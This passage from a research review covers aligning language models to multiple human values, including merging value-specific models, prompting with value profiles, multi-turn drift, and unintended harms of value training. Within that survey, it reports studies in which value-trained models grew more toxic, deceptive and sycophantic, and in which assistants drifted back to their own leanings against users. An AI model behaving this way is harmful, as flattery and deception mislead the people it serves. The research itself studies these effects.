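- merging: train one model per value, then combine their parameters with chosen weights
- conditioning: describe the user's profile in the prompt and have one model follow it

Weighted objectives require training a new model for every mix of values. With ten values and five possible weights for each, that would be nearly ten million models. Merging requires only ten models, but their shifts can interfere with each other. Conditioning requires one model, and its success depends on how faithfully that model follows the description.

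Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation*, tried to improve merging. They trained Llama-2-7B on one value at a time and added a penalty whenever the new shift in parameters was statistically dependent on the earlier ones. They then merged the models with weights that could each go up to 1, instead of having to add up to 1. The last two columns above differ in this limit on the weights. They kept the mixtures that no other mixture beat on both values. The table shows how much each part contributed on a dataset of about 160,000 dialogues, scored by reward models whose units have no absolute meaning.

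| Version | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| Neither change | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| Wider range of weights only | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Independence penalty only | 1.56 | 0.52 |
| Both | 1.66 | 0.61 |

Most of the improvement came from the penalty. Each shift worked about as well alone as one trained without the penalty, so the improvement seems to come from how the shifts combine. The method also offered better tradeoffs than weighted objectives and ordinary merging on both datasets.

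Their measure of interference is flawed because it treats any large product of two values' gradients as a sign of conflict, when only a negative product indicates conflict. The penalty therefore discourages dependence between values whether that dependence helps or harms. This may be worthwhile for helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict in training, but for tradition and conformity it could remove the benefit shown in the bottom row of the previous table.

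Xu and colleagues tested helpfulness, harmlessness and safety, with a further check on honesty, but they didn't test any of Schwartz's values. Their method's independent parameters also can't remove a conflict in the options themselves, because no wedding toast can be both exactly like last year's and completely new.

### Asking a model for several values at once

Conditioning avoids merging, but a model may not follow all parts of a profile equally closely. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) told ten models to answer as a person who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects a given value, right or duty, and they tested 32 of these. Other language models gave unstable ratings when they scored the strength of a value in a text directly, so the researchers had a model rank each answer against reference texts of known strength and converted the ranks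 to a score from −10 to 10.

Models responded unevenly to the two directions. When told to reject values such as benevolence, Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet barely changed their responses, while Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed theirs a lot. Some of this resistance was refusal rather than inability, as when Claude declined to play someone who rejects the well-being of people close to them.

The results also varied by value. Conformity hardly changed in either direction. Hedonism rose when requested but was hard to lower. Security mostly fell, because the models' ordinary answers already favored it and left little room for it to rise.

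When models were given two similar values at once, they combined them roughly as requested, and a model told to favor one twice as strongly did so. Opposed values traded off against each other. Models asked to reject both conformity and hedonism often lowered one sharply while lowering the other less or raising it slightly. People can put little weight on both values, but the models had trouble portraying such a person.

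When the prompt specified five values, the one marked as strongly valued dominated the answer, while those marked for rejection mostly moved toward neutral. When the prompt specified strong universalism and strong rejection of benevolence, universalism usually dominated and raised benevolence. Strong universalism could also lower conformity, even when the prompt specified slightly more conformity.

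This is a problem for the users who most need a stated profile. If Marta says she is strongly attached to tradition and mildly attached to her independence, the model may play a strongly traditional person and leave out her attachment to independence. All ten models are well behind current ones, and newer models may follow mixed profiles better.

Value profiles did help in one practical test, though it covered groups rather than individuals. Kim and colleagues built profiles for 22 demographic groups from a small share of each group's survey answers, then had three models predict each group's most common opinions. Average accuracy was 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points higher when the models were given a profile based on Schwartz's values than when they were given only the group's name.

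### When the model and the user disagree

A single answer is weak evidence of how a model behaves over a whole conversation. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) set up ten-turn conversations between two language models, one playing the user and the other the assistant. Half of the scenarios set self-direction against security, and the other half universalism against power. They steered the assistant toward one value with prompts or changes to its activations, while the simulated user pushed toward the same value or the opposite one. After each turn, they estimated the balance between the two values from the assistant's activations.

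Without any steering, all three assistant models leaned toward self-direction and universalism. When only the user pushed, the assistant tended to follow. When the user and the steering pushed in opposite directions, the side the model already favored prevailed in 39 of 48 cases.

Liscio and colleagues conclude that the model's own bias determines which side prevails. A simpler explanation is that the two pushes cancel, like the two customers' rewards, if they are about equally strong. The model would then stay where it started, and its initial bias would prevail in every case without any resistance to change. Under either explanation, whoever wants to move the model away from its starting point has to push harder than whoever wants to keep it there.

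Early success could also be misleading. With a prompt favoring self-direction and a user favoring security, Qwen3-14B scored 2.1 toward self-direction in its first reply and between 0.1 and 0.4 from the second reply on. The opening message was the same in every condition, so the drop came as soon as the user could push back. Llama-3.1-8B had returned to universalism by the seventh turn even though both the prompt and the user urged it toward power.

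Changing the activations shifted the model in the intended direction more reliably but could make its text incoherent. When one such method steered Qwen3-14B toward security, the model's coherence fell from about 84 out of 100 to 25, and it repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Steering it toward self-direction did not cause this problem.

The users were simulated, and the measure is a difference between two values, so it can't show whether one rose or the other fell. Still, if real conversations go the same way, personalization won't work equally well for everyone. A user who shares the model's leanings gets a good fit without it, but someone like Marta, who puts security and custom first, may get an assistant that reflects her priorities at first and then drifts back to telling her to follow her own path.

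### Harms that come with particular values

Training a model on a value profile can also produce behavior that nobody requested. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Llama-2 7B on 154 profiles in *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*. Fourteen were extreme, with one value or one of Schwartz's four groups of values at the top of the scale and all other values at the bottom. The other 140 came from European Social Survey respondents who most resembled those extremes. The table compares the results with other versions of the model.

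| Version of the model | Chance of toxic text | Negative statements about disfavored groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.0% | 7.6% |
| Trained on general instructions (two datasets) | 4.9% and 5.9% | 15.9% and 15.5% |
| Trained to correct grammar | 5.2% | 11.7% |
| Trained to summarize dialogues | 17.6% | 22.4% |
| Value profile in the prompt, no training | 17.7% | 16.3% |
| Trained on value profiles | 30.9% | 18.5% |

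The last column fits the earlier reading that fine-tuning itself causes most of the added risk, but the toxicity figures don't. Value training nearly doubled the risk of toxicity, while most other training lowered it. Only five of the more than 8,000 training texts scored as potentially toxic, so the texts weren't the source of the increase. Putting the profile in the prompt left toxicity almost unchanged, which is one reason to favor conditioning.

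Models that gave hedonism more weight produced more harmful answers about sexual content and physical harm. More weight on power went with more hate speech but less deception and fewer privacy violations, and more weight on achievement went with less hate speech. Choi and colleagues explain these patterns with psychological research on people.

Some patterns fit that explanation poorly. Universalism, the value of caring about everyone, had one of the strongest links to deception. Telling the value-trained models to disregard universalism lowered their harmfulness on deceptive requests from 3.43 to 2.69 on a five-point scale, more than telling them to be safe did (to 2.91). The researchers estimated the effects of ten values on 25 categories of harm, so about a dozen of the 250 results would look significant by chance. The original model was no safer on deceptive requests (3.51), so it had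 few safeguards that the training could weaken.

By contrast, the later study *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behavior* (2026) found that training models on positive values made them safer. But training on any of the 15 values it tested also made the models more validating and sycophantic. As with steering toward one value, the training also brought out related values and sometimes contrasting ones.

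### The dispute over personalization

Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that pooled training serves an average user who may not exist. If 60% of raters want direct answers and 40% want careful caveats, a model trained on all of them will be direct with everyone. People in the minority on several such questions get a model that fits them poorly on all of them, and the raters who set the standard are disproportionately Western, educated and English-speaking. On this view, personalization helps people with unusual preferences without making the model worse for the majority.

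That last claim is true only if the system knows what each person wants. When it guesses from correlations or demographics, its errors fall mostly on people who don't fit the pattern, the same people personalization is supposed to help. For example, a traditional woman who also values her independence gets poor service from a model built for the average user, and might get worse service from one that has classified her as traditional.

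Critics also worry that a system fitted closely to someone can narrow what she hears by always confirming her views, or manipulate her by using what it knows about her weak points. Gârbacea accepts these risks and adds that satisfying people's present preferences too well may keep them from developing new ones. The reply is that a uniform model also shapes people, by pushing everyone toward the same norms. That is a fair reason not to treat the uniform model as neutral, but it doesn't reduce the other risks.

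Gârbacea proposes limits on personalization that depend on the subject. A system could freely vary its tone, length and technical level. It should be transparent and give users control on value-laden topics, and keep facts and safety rules the same for everyone. The evidence supports this division, because personalization helps most clearly with style, where a wrong guess does little harm, and the side effects appear when developers train or steer models toward values.

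An assistant also needs to know when it may act on a guess about someone's values. In the example above, the guess that Marta is below average on self-direction has a 19% chance of being wrong. If one question would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile whenever a mistake would be more than about five times as bad as the bother of answering. By that test, the assistant can book the seaside hotel and let her change it, but it should ask before telling the school in her name that she would rather leave the new curriculum to her superiors.
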